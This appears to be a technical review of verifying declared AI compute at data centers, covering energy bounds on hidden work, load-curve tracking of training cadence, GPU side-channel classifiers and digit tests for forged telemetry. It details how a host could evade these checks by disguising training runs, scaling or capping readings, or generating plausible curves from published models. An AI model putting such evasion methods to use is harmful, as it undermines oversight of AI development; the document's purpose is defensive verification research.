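X ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + ΔE₀] / q

Dividing by M gives the limit that the energy budget places on β:

energy limit = h × (r_max − r_min)/q + ΔE₀/(q × M)

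For the A100 this is 2.14h + 0.26. The limit rises with h, because more declared work gives the host more energy to misattribute.

The hidden work must also fit into the available time. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h for hidden work. The hidden format runs γ times as fast, so:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

For the A100 this is 2(1 − h), and β is the smaller of the two limits.

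| Declared share of capacity (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case for the verifier is where the limits cross, at h = 0.42 and β = 1.16. The host could then hide about 2.8 times as much computation as it declares. β can exceed 1 because the 8-bit operations run faster than the 16-bit ones that define M.

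### Testing the bound

The bound assumes that every quantity takes the value most favorable to the host, which may be impossible for any real schedule of work. So Kimpson and colleagues also tried to cheat. In each ten-second trial, an honest run multiplied 16-bit matrices with values that take a lot of energy to multiply, then idled. The cheating run did the same number of multiplications with values that take less energy and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. It passed if its total energy use stayed within three standard deviations of the honest average.

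The cheating runs passed with hidden work equal to 0.19 of the machine's capacity at h = 0.10 and 0.41 at h = 0.216. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. In the test at 0.41, the cheating run that used the most energy came within 1% of the alarm level.

It is less clear how useful the hidden computation would be. The hidden work in these runs took 0.54 pJ per operation, close to the 0.51 pJ of multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. When Kimpson and colleagues ran a piece of a real language model in 8-bit format, each operation added at least 2.53 pJ. At that rate, the energy that ran hidden work on 0.41 of the machine's capacity would be enough for only about 0.09. The 0.41 figure is therefore a weaker result than it seems, although a host might find useful work that takes less energy per operation than the examples they measured.

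The figures also come from one model of chip, with energy read from the chip's own counter. A Rubin GPU is about 4.4 times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, compared with 2 times for the A100. If everything else stayed the same, this difference would raise the worst case from 1.16 to about 1.6. A host that declared 8-bit training would have less room to misreport, because 4-bit training is only twice as fast as 8-bit training.

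### What lowers the bound

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how the worst case falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition added | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| Trusted meter, and confirmation of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware and knows the clock speed at which the host ran it | 0.34 |
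| Any hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model pieces they measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and holding data throughout, which narrows the range of overhead | 0.059 |

Only the second row adds a right that an agreement could grant, which is to rerun the host's work. Rerunning it shows how much energy it uses, so the host can no longer pass off low-energy work as high-energy work. The β of 0.34 assumes that the verifier's hardware matches the host's to within 0.05 pJ per operation. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which is a closer match than that. With a mismatch of 0.2 pJ, the paper's figure for chips from different vendors, β would be about 0.54.

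Rerunning the work is almost useless if the clock speed is unknown, because the host could have run the same work at a lower voltage. In that case β stays at about 1. The clock speed could come from the chip's own signed records, from a policy that fixes it across the site, or from an antenna that picks up the chip's radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues judge that none of these is ready for use.

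The last two rows are assumptions about the host's behavior, and the one about hidden work helps more. Without any rerunning, putting 2.53 pJ into their formula gives a worst case of about 0.40, almost as low as with rerunning. A verifier who cares only about large training runs could reasonably make this assumption, but would need measurements of much more than two pieces of one model. Assuming instead that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers lowers the first row to 0.66.

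These figures rely on total energy alone. The pattern of power over time is separate evidence, mostly about what kind of work ran.

### Accounting for chip-hours

A verifier can avoid converting energy into operations by counting chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were active. In one of the methods Baker and colleagues propose, electricity meters on the cabinets that feed the servers show which chips were active, and the verifier calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed:

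chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Suppose the example facility declares one training run of 10²⁶ operations in a 30-day month. At half of peak speed in 8-bit format, the run needs about 3.2 million GPU-hours. The site's 27,800 GPUs provide 20 million GPU-hours in that month, so if all of them were active, the run would account for only 16% of their time.

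The host could claim that its inefficient software reached only a tenth of peak speed, which would explain 79%. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the verifier assume efficient operation. An honest host with poor software would then fail the check, so they suggest basing the assumption on speeds that similar sites achieve and offering technical help to hosts that fall short.

They also suggest working out a "menu of options" for each chip, such as one amount of training or another amount of inference (running a finished model for users). The host then shows the results of one option. This has a loophole when chips differ. Suppose one server could do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another could do 200 of A or 100 of B. The host claims 100 units of A from the first server and 100 of B from the second, but runs B on the first and A on the second. This produces 200 units of each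 job, so the host can show the claimed results and keep another 100 units of each. Requiring hosts to assign jobs efficiently closes the loophole.

### If the meter or the declaration is false

The β calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran. If the host invents the declared work, it can use all of that work's energy and time for hidden work. At h = 0.42, it could fill the whole period with hidden 8-bit work, which gives a β of 2. Possible defenses include repeating parts of the declared work and using Kimpson's current monitor. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows in which forbidden training ran, including training that he disguised in five ways, but it needs a probe on every GPU.

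If the host controls the meter, only the capacity limit remains, because the energy alarm sounds only when energy is too high and the host can report any figure. This raises β from 0.47 to 1.8 for a host that declares 10% of its capacity, but doesn't change β for a host that declares 60% or more, because capacity was already the tighter limit. The verifier then depends on its own count of the chips and on proof that the declared work ran.

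A verifier can partly restore the energy limit with an outside estimate. If inspectors measured the heat in the cooling water with their own instruments, to within 2.8%, they would have to tolerate readings about 6.5% too high, or 26 W on a 400 W chip, to hold false alarms to 1%. Adding this tolerance to the overhead range raises the worst case only from 1.16 to about 1.24, because the uncertainty about energy per operation is much larger. Under the strictest conditions, the tolerance would raise β from 0.059 to about 0.09, so precise metering becomes worthwhile only once the verifier has narrowed down the energy per operation. Both figures treat a whole site as one large chip. Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a site, where the host can also choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips.

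## Checking the load curve against the declared workload

Total energy gives only a loose limit on hidden computation, as Kimpson and colleagues showed with β. The load curve, which records how power rises and falls over time, is separate evidence about the kind of work a site runs. Training a large model and answering users' requests load the same chips in different patterns, so an analyst can compare the reported curve with the work the host declared.

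### What training looks like on a meter

In synchronous training, each GPU processes its share of the data, then exchanges results with the others before any of them starts the next step. Power is high while the GPUs compute and usually lower while they communicate. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the compute phase at 55–80% of each cycle and cite grid monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second. In their load model, power falls by about 30% during communication. If the example facility ran one training job on all its chips, its IT power would swing by about 30 MW roughly once a second.

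Other accounts of the swing differ. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second at the end of a step. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the communication phase as a brief spike in power instead of a dip. But all these patterns repeat once per step, so the cycle's frequency is more dependable evidence than its size or shape.

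Vercellino and colleagues measured the power draw of real jobs ten times a second on servers with four H100 GPUs each. When they trained an image generator on 16 servers, the power swung between about 12 and 48 kW, mostly because the job occasionally paused to generate test images. Both the average power and the size of the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers. Independent fluctuations would partly cancel, so their total would grow only with the square root of the number of servers. If each of the example facility's 386 racks fluctuated by 20%, the facility's total would fluctuate by about 1% if the racks were independent and by 20% if they fluctuated in step.

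Measurements of whole facilities are rarer. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a year of grid measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion that showed a cycle of about 0.40 hertz. Engineers first mistook the cycle for a grid stability problem. The review attributes it to computing work but does not identify the work.

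Training power also drops at longer intervals. A job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can resume after a failure, and many GPUs sit idle during the save. *EasyRider* reports that checkpoints, restarts and faults cause a drop every few minutes, often at unpredictable times. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that power can fall within seconds toward the level of idle chips, which it puts at 20–25% of full power.

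Failures become frequent in large jobs. If each GPU stops the job once in ten years on average, a job that uses all 27,800 GPUs at the example facility would stop seven or eight times a day, and its power would take minutes to climb back each time. Lesser faults slow the iteration cadence without stopping the job, because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU. Studies that Kimpson and colleagues cite found that overheated chips and congested network links can cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours.

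A site also runs more than one job. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) attributes a slower variation in facility power to job scheduling, on top of the fast cycle within each job. However, Mughees and colleagues report that a single long training run looks much like a steady industrial load at hourly resolution.

### What inference looks like

Inference load follows user demand. Mughees and colleagues describe pronounced daily and weekly patterns, with occasional surges caused by events. Within those patterns, power varies irregularly from second to second because requests arrive at random and the computation each one needs is unknown until the model finishes answering.

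The model handles each request in two steps. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, briefly using the chip's full computing speed. In decoding, it writes the answer piece by piece, at a pace set by how fast the chip can read its memory. Serving software adds and removes requests at every step of decoding, so Kimpson and colleagues model decoding as noise spread over a wide range of frequencies, with no single rhythm.

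Inference also leaves more of the hardware's power capacity unused. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements from cloud data centers in which training clusters peaked within about 3% of their rated power, while inference clusters stayed about 21% below it.

| Time scale | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| About a second | A regular cycle, in step across all chips in the job | Irregular bursts that partly cancel across chips |
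| Minutes | Sudden drops at checkpoints, failures and restarts | Fairly smooth changes as demand shifts |
| Days and weeks | Nearly flat while a job runs | Daily and weekly rhythm, with surges around events |

### Tracking a wandering cadence

A cycle at one fixed frequency is easy to find, because it puts a sharp peak in the power spectrum (the breakdown of a signal by frequency). But the cadence of a real run drifts, and over several minutes the peak smears out. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a tone whose pitch changes. It works on a five-minute power record in three steps:

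1. Cut the record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculate the spectrum of each. Between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, this gives 23 narrow frequency bands per frame.
2. For each band in each frame, calculate L, the natural logarithm of the band's power divided by the median power of all 23 bands in that frame.
3. Find the path through the frames, choosing one band per frame, that has the highest score V.

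The score is:

V = (sum of L along the path − total number of bands moved between frames) / 36

Moving the path by one band lowers its score by one unit, which is as much as the path gains in a single frame from a band 2.7 times as strong as the median. A training run produces a strong band in every frame, and these bands lie close together, so the path gains a high L each time and loses little by moving. Inference produces chance peaks in scattered bands, and the penalty for jumping between them cancels much of the gain. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one quickly by keeping, at each frame, only the best path that ends in each band.

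Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on simulated data centers. They took the training load from Ko and Zhu's model and added a slow drift in the cadence. One large training run accounted for 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (which adapt an existing model) shared the rest. In the comparison set, inference replaced the large run. They set the threshold at about 0.91 so that 1% of the comparison records exceeded it. One plotted inference record scored 0.73.

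The tracker detected all of the training runs when the cadence drifted with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% at 1.5 hertz. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift, 59% at 0.1 hertz and 23% at 0.4 hertz. A benchmark that used the exact average spectra of both kinds of simulated load, which no real verifier would have, detected every run. The tracker therefore missed very few of the runs that could be detected from the simulated records.

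### The meter it needs

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

| Meter | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly all |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |

Two readings a second can capture cycles of up to one hertz, and half of the simulated cadences were faster than that. The tracker still found them because a fast cycle sampled too slowly appears as a slower one. Many meters filter out fast variation to prevent this effect. With such a meter, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the verifier would need about 3.4 readings a second. A data request should therefore limit averaging as well as specify a sampling rate, and that rate should be four readings a second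 instead of two if the meter has a filter.

Equipment between the chips and the meter can weaken the signal too. When the simulated power system removed 90–100% of the variation around 1.0 to 1.2 hertz, detection fell to 45–63%. Honest sites also have reasons to smooth their power. Cheerla reports that the U.S. utility Southern Company limits a facility's power variation to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 hertz, measured in bands 0.1 hertz wide. A training run that swung the example facility's power by 30 MW at a steady cadence would probably break that limit, so the site would have to reduce the swing before it reached the grid meter.

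### The cost of hiding

A host that knows about the tracker can try to disguise a training run. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight disguises at 46 settings in total, and the tracker still detected at least 95% of the five-minute records at 43 of them. Among the disguises that slow the run down, the most effective setting hid 24% of records and made the run take about 2.6 times as long.

Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid most of the records. The most effective version hid 73% of them without slowing the chips, but in a test on a small language model, the disguised run needed 93% more computation than the honest run to reach the same loss (a measure of the model's errors). It still needed 81% more when the settings were tuned separately for each run. Another version hid 55% of records and needed 267% more computation.

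These rates are for five minutes of data, but real runs last for weeks. When the tracker used a test that accumulates evidence over time and wrongly flags about one honest facility in a thousand, it caught 44% of the runs with the most effective disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Longer monitoring would probably not catch most of the rest, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not grow on average.

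If the 93% overhead applied at the example facility, the 2,800 GPUs hidden by the small lie would need about 93 days instead of 48 to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. This would be a serious delay, but a determined state might accept it. The estimate is uncertain because the test model had only 30 million parameters and trained on a single GPU. Kimpson and colleagues say they don't know whether the overhead would be the same for the largest models.

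A small hidden run might escape the tracker without a disguise. Kimpson and colleagues tested main training runs that made up as little as 20% of the load, and the tracker caught every run at that level. The 10 MW in the small lie is only 10% of the example facility's IT power, which is below the range they tested.

### How far to trust the simulations

Every detection rate for the tracker comes from simulated power. Ko and Zhu took their model's parameters from published measurements but could not test the model against data from a real facility because operators keep that data secret. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and did not check it against measured records, though they made the inference load noisy to make detection harder. They planned a study with an outside meter on real multi-GPU training but lacked the hardware. A single GPU is a poor substitute because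 it has no other GPUs to communicate with. On one A100, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%.

According to Cheerla, almost all simulation studies of oscillations caused by data-center workloads use artificial load profiles or profiles derived from chip readings. The 96% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a tracker could do if real facilities resemble the model. To set the threshold, a verifier would need records from each monitored site that contain no training.

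The tracker also detects a rhythm, and other loads can have the same rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model:

- a program that does all the calculations of training and then discards the result
- a program that calculates the changes to a model without applying them
- a loop of ordinary calculations with a training-like cycle
- an oscillating power controller
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

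They scored these loads with three classifiers. Two used the tracker's score along with other features of the record, and the third used the shape of the power curve. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, all three labeled at least 97% of the records from each of the five loads as training.

Some honest sites may have loads like these, because servers that do only prefill or work through a large batch of stored requests may repeat the same steps at a regular pace. Chip hardware can also produce a rhythm. The A100's power management created a cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz whenever its load varied, and the 0.40 hertz cycle in Dominion's measurements lies in that range. The match may be a coincidence, since the controllers on thousands of chips would not normally oscillate in step. An alarm from the tracker is a reason to ask the host what was running, and the host may have a good answer.

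### Measurements on real chips

Three studies have tested detection on real GPUs, with much more detailed data than a facility meter provides.

| Study | Instrument | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 930 undisguised recordings of 5 seconds, plus 680 disguised | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
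| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters on nine GPU models | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200 | 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | All windows flagged |

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single GPU and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 AI models in training and inference, along with 25 tasks unrelated to AI, and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference, and non-AI work. The classifier was 97% accurate on AI models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the optimizer update, when the GPU changes the model's parameters at the end of a step. The current drops because memory speed limits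 this phase.

They also disguised training as inference in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28–69%. They retrained the classifier on three of the disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training for every disguise except one, which mixed inference with occasional updates to a small fraction of the model's parameters. Adding a rule that checks for the brief drop in current raised detection of this disguise to at least 98%.

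Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used only readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises for training jobs and then retrained their classifier to catch them, ending with 20 families of disguise. Each time, they tested the classifier on a family it had not seen. It caught 92.2% on average, and at least 99.6% when the disguised job ran on several GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2% as this average, but Rahman and Tajdari give that figure for their data as a whole. The classifier did worst, catching 43–87%, on disguises designed by someone who could inspect an earlier version of it. Without disguises of that kind, the average was 95.2%.

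The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. With 27,800 GPUs all doing permitted work, a monitor with that error rate would flag about 850 of them at any moment. A verifier could set a stricter threshold or look for groups of chips that are flagged together, but would then miss more small jobs.

A larger problem is that these results hold only if the host cannot forge the counters. Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing forgery would require tamper-resistant read-out, signed transmission to the verifier, and protection for the monitoring software. A host that supplies its own counter records can send copies of records from a permitted job. The researchers compared the counters' power readings with those from a plug-in wall meter, but only on one desktop computer.

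Kimpson's "signature check" needs no examples of forbidden work. It records the GPU's current during the work the host declares, then flags anything that looks different. He fitted a model to one set of recordings and used a separate set to choose the threshold. On the test day he hid training inside declared inference 192 times. The monitor detected all 188 episodes he could score, with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest of these episodes lasted about five seconds.

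The check depends on the quality of those recordings. If they leave out something that the host really does, the monitor usually raises obvious false alarms. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle GPU, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle, which an inspector would notice quickly. But false alarms did not reveal the omission when he left the idle recordings out of the model and kept them in the set used to choose the threshold. The model scored those recordings as anomalous, which raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

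Corrupted recordings weaken the check without warning, as happened when 18 windows of training raised the threshold. If the recordings used to fit the model include training, the check also treats training as normal. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor flagged none of the windows from another run of full fine-tuning. Inspectors therefore need to control what the GPU does while they record it. They also need recordings from several days, because a model fitted to four minutes of one day's inference wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

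An alarm from the signature check shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which is narrower than what the classifiers show. On the test day, ordinary non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm for 99.8% of their running time. Those alarms are correct if the host promised to run nothing but the declared workload, but they could overwhelm inspectors at a site with varied work. Kimpson tested one small model on one GPU, and it is unclear how many recordings a site that serves dozens of models would need.

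### When the host supplies the curve

Every result so far assumes that the readings are true. If the host supplies the load curve, the analyst can look for the same features, but a missing feature could also mean that somebody invented the record.

Suppose the host declares a large training run and supplies four readings a second, but the record shows no cycle from the training iterations. The host may have smoothed its load for the utility, perhaps with batteries, or it may have made the numbers up. The analyst can ask for readings from the distribution units near the server racks, where the cycle should be visible if the smoothing happens closer to the grid. If the cycle is missing there too, the host needs another explanation for its absence.

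The host's training log gives a second check because it lists when each step finished. If steps took 1.11 seconds on average, the power should cycle at 0.90 hertz. In Ko and Zhu's model, step length varies by about 10%, so counting the cycles in an hour of data would give the average step time to within about 0.2%. If the run slows by 5% in the log, the power cycle should slow by 5% in the same minutes. A forger who invents the power record has to keep it consistent with the log in these details for the whole run.

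The cycle should also appear at the same moment in every unit that feeds the job. If a forger creates records for 50 distribution units separately, each with a believable swing of 30%, the swings will be out of step and mostly cancel, so the site's total will swing by about 4 MW instead of 30 MW. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* notes that one job spread over several campuses produces the same rhythm at each, so a verifier with a trusted meter at one campus can compare that meter's readings with the host's record for another.

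An invented training record may also lack failures. A large run that went weeks without a sudden stop would be hard to believe, and every stop in the record should match an entry in the host's repair log. A forger who adds failures also has to forge the matching log entries and produce the replaced parts.

For inference, the analyst can check the load curve against the calendar. A service whose users live mostly in one country should be quieter at 4 a.m. there, and its load should change on weekends and public holidays. If the host covers a holiday week with data copied from an ordinary week, the holiday will look like a working day. But a service with users around the world has a flatter curve, and a host can honestly fill quiet hours with batch work, so the analyst needs to know what the site declared for those hours before treating a flat night as suspicious.

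The record should also respond to the weather. Cooling power does, and the PUE checks rely on this. The 1–2% daily change in computing speed that Meta observed would shift a 0.90 hertz cadence by roughly 0.01 to 0.02 hertz, which is large enough to measure in an hourly average. A forger who generates the cadence from a random process would probably leave out this shift.

A verifier can compare the reported load with large disturbances on the power grid, which have known dates and are outside the host's control. According to Cheerla, about 3,800 MW of data-center load in the region around Northern Virginia switched to backup power on July 22, 2026, after a single fault on a transmission line. If a host in the affected area reports an undisturbed load for that day, the verifier should ask why. There could be an innocent reason, because sites respond very differently to voltage dips. Cheerla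 describes one site that shed about 20% of its load during one dip but all of it during a milder dip in another event, and a second site that went through four dips without reducing its load. The verifier should also ask about a sudden drop on a day with no recorded grid fault, though an internal failure could cause it.

### Why a plausible curve is weak evidence

A host can pass nearly all of these tests by scaling its true record. If the example facility multiplies every reading by 0.6, the iteration cadence keeps its frequency, and the failures, holidays and grid disturbances keep their times. The 30 MW swing becomes 18 MW, which is still 30% of the reported load. Scaling therefore hides how much computing the facility did without changing the evidence about what kind it was.

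Scaling may show up in the drops in power, but nowhere else. Suppose the host declares all 27,800 GPUs and says that it limits their power to keep the site at 60 MW. A power limit lowers what busy chips draw but not what idle chips draw. If idle chips draw a fifth of full power, the site's IT power should fall to about 20 MW when the whole job stops, but the scaled record would show 12 MW. Under the small lie, the record would show 18 MW instead of 20 MW, and a few switched-off racks could explain the difference. To avoid a mismatch, the host has to lower the peaks by a larger factor than the low points, or hide some of the GPUs as well.

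Capping is easier to spot than scaling. In Ko and Zhu's model, compute-phase power varies by about 5% from step to step. If the compute phases of a run average 100 MW and the host caps the record at 90 MW, about 98% of them will be recorded as exactly 90 MW.

A host that wants to invent a record from nothing can also use research on detecting training, which describes what training looks like. Vercellino and colleagues published their measured power profiles and a method that combines them with statistics about job schedules and user requests to produce a load curve for a whole facility. They designed the method for planning power supplies. Such curves would have a daily rhythm and realistic jobs. An analyst who judges a host's record by its resemblance to the published models could not tell whether the host had used those models to generate it.

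So passing these tests is only weak evidence that a host's telemetry is genuine. Even if half of all forgers would make a mistake that the tests always catch, a pass would lower a 10% probability of forgery only to about 5%. If the verifier believes that this host, if it forged its data, would simply scale its true readings, a pass barely changes that probability.

If the host must send a hash of its data every five minutes, inventing a record is harder, because the host has to make up each failure and each response to a grid fault within minutes of the event. Scaling real readings is still easy, because software can multiply each one as it arrives.

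## Digit tests

A digit test counts how often each numeral appears at a given position in the recorded numbers, such as the first or last digit, and compares the counts with those that genuine data should produce. It uses no information about the equipment, so a verifier who has only the host's records can run it. Accountants, election researchers and pollution researchers have all tried digit tests, with mixed results.

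### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, about 30% of the entries begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford documented it in 1938 with more than 20,000 numbers. Benford's law gives the share of numbers whose first digit is d:

share(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Benford's law applies to data that spread fairly smoothly over several powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal percentage changes. Going from 1 to 2 is a doubling and covers 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10, while going from 9 to 10 is an increase of only 11% and covers 4.6%. In data that fit the law, the share of values beginning with each digit is close to the share of the scale that digit covers. If the data all lie within a narrow range, the shares depend on where that range is.

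The usual way to compare a record with the law is a chi-square test:

χ² = sum over the nine digits of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

If the data follow Benford's law, χ² averages 8 and exceeds 20.1 about 1% of the time. Suppose a host submits forged energy totals for 1,000 computing jobs, with every first digit equally common.

| First digit | Share under the law | Expected count | Forger's count | Contribution to χ² |
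|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 301 | 111 | 119.8 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 176 | 111 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 125 | 111 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 97 | 111 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 79 | 111 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 67 | 111 | 29.1 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 58 | 111 | 48.7 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 51 | 111 | 70.3 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 46 | 111 | 93.3 |

The total is about 402, far above the threshold of 20.1.

A Benford's law test can't detect a host that multiplies its true totals by 0.6. Multiplying by a constant moves every number the same distance along the logarithmic scale, so data that followed the law will still follow it.

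### Facility data that could follow the law

Power readings from a data center don't spread over several powers of ten, so they don't follow Benford's law. Suppose a site honestly reports readings spread evenly between 55 and 65 MW. Every reading begins with 5 or 6, but Benford's law predicts that only 14.6% would. With 1,000 readings, χ² is about 5,900. Even with 20 readings it is about 118, so the test would flag every site with a steady load.

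In a less extreme case, *Reliability Assessment of PM2.5 Concentration Monitoring Data* (2024) tested daily averages of fine-particle pollution in 283 Chinese cities from 2015 to 2022. The share of every first digit fell outside the range expected under Benford's law. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence of forgery, because most values fell in a narrow range, from the tens to the hundreds, and the data set had more than 800,000 records. With that many records, the test flags a digit whose share differs from the expected one by as little as 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers instead predicted each city's annual pollution from weather, population and industry, fewer than 2% of the values were outliers.

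*Global variation in GHG emissions disclosure quality* (Myllymäki, Pham and Sihvonen, 2026) lists the conditions that accounting researchers use to decide whether data should follow Benford's law. The numbers should measure the size of something, not act as labels. Small values should outnumber large ones, and the data should have no built-in minimum or maximum other than zero. Facility power fails the last condition because idle equipment sets a minimum and the chips' rating sets a maximum.

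Energy totals for individual jobs are better suited to digit tests because they vary widely. At the example facility, a one-minute test on a single GPU uses about 0.06 kWh, while a month-long run on all 27,800 GPUs uses about 72 million kWh. The energy that batteries supply in each power dip, or that generators produce in each run, might also vary widely enough. But genuine job logs might not follow Benford's law if, for example, they contain thousands of identical jobs or a time limit cuts many jobs off at 24 hours. A site that spends months on one training run would have too few totals to test. Before using the test, the analyst should check that job logs known to be genuine, preferably from the same site, follow the law.

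### Benford tests on pollution records

Beijing's environmental bureau published a daily air quality index, and the number of "Blue Sky Days", with an index of 100 or less, counted toward officials' performance reviews. The U.S. Embassy published its own readings, which provided an outside record for comparison. Stoerk (2015), in *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, found that the official data fit Benford's law poorly until the end of 2012 and closely from then on, while the fit of the Embassy's data did not change. Stoerk concluded that officials had probably misreported the index until 2012 and then stopped.

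The limit of 100 made false Blue Sky Days easier to detect with a first-digit test, because changing a reading of 102 to 98 changes its first digit from 1 to 9. With a limit of 150, the test would have missed a change from 152 to 148, because both numbers start with 1. Stoerk also warns that neither the Benford test nor the pile-up of days just below the limit would reveal a shift of the whole distribution. A host that multiplies every reading by 0.6 would cause such a shift.

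The date the misreporting ended is less certain than the misreporting itself. The bureau changed its index from three pollutants to six on December 31, 2012, and Stoerk had only 78 days of official data after the change. The Embassy's readings make it unlikely that the air had changed, but they don't separate the effect of more honest reporting from that of the new formula.

Self-reported greenhouse gas emissions are probably closer to what an agreement would collect from data centers. Myllymäki and colleagues analyzed 23,000 annual figures from 10,448 companies in 42 countries, and the first digits in the full sample generally followed Benford's law. They then sorted the countries into three groups by governance and climate engagement, and repeatedly drew 300 random figures from each group. In all three groups, a digit's share differed from the law by about 1.4 percentage points on average,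 which they treat as a violation.

That result is weaker than it sounds because, in samples of 300, numbers that follow the law perfectly would still differ from it by about 1.36 points on average. The draws are therefore consistent with either honest reporting everywhere or forgery that the test can't detect. Two other tests, for small year-to-year reductions and for figures just below round numbers, found differences between the groups. Myllymäki and colleagues also cite a study of daily emissions data that followed the law in 2020 but not in 2021. A result like that is hard to interpret without an outside record such as the Embassy's.

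### The dispute over Benford tests in elections

Vote counts from polling stations also cover a narrow range, because most stations serve similar numbers of voters. The political scientist Walter Mebane therefore tested their second digits. Under Benford's law, second-digit frequencies fall only slightly, from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9.

Joseph Deckert, Mikhail Myagkov and Peter Ordeshook criticized the method in 2011. They simulated fair and fraudulent elections and examined real ones whose honesty other investigations had assessed. They found no pattern in which elections agreed with the law, and compared the method's success rate to a coin toss. Mebane replied that their simulations did not resemble real elections and that they had applied the test to totals for areas that were too large. He also argued that any useful test would have to account for other influences on the digits.

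Neither side showed that the simple test was reliable. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, describe Benford-based evidence about Russian elections as "now deemed inconclusive", citing Mebane's own later papers among their sources. Researchers have since looked for alternatives. Medzihorsky's *Election Fraud* (2015) extends digit tests to elections in which officials altered only some of the returns. *A novel Benford-based approach for detecting statistical anomalies in precinct-level election data* (2026) tests the last two digits instead of the leading ones, partly because first-digit tests need data with a wide range.

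A Benford test is useful for telemetry only if genuine records follow Benford's law and forged ones don't. No published study seems to have established either for data centers.

### How people invent last digits

Last-digit tests require weaker assumptions. If a meter records 61.37 MW, the load determines the 6 and probably the 1, but the 7 is mostly noise, so each numeral should be the last digit about 10% of the time. Beber and Scacco (2012) prove in *What the Numbers Say* that this holds for a wide class of distributions. In simulations, they find that it fails when the standard deviation is below about ten units of the last digit, when many values pile up at a fixed maximum, or when very small counts are common.

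People who invent numbers find it hard to produce even digits. Beber and Scacco review experiments in which subjects tried to write random digits:

- Twenty students who each wrote 2,500 digits used 1, 2 and 3 too often. They also wrote too many neighboring pairs, such as 23, and too few repeated ones.
- Of 458 students who each wrote 25 digits, 70% never wrote the same digit twice in a row. With true random digits, only 8% would avoid it.
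- Forty-six students, scientists and office staff invented missing lottery numbers. Education and training in statistics did not make people any better at it.

Paying subjects to randomize well did not remove the biases in other experiments.

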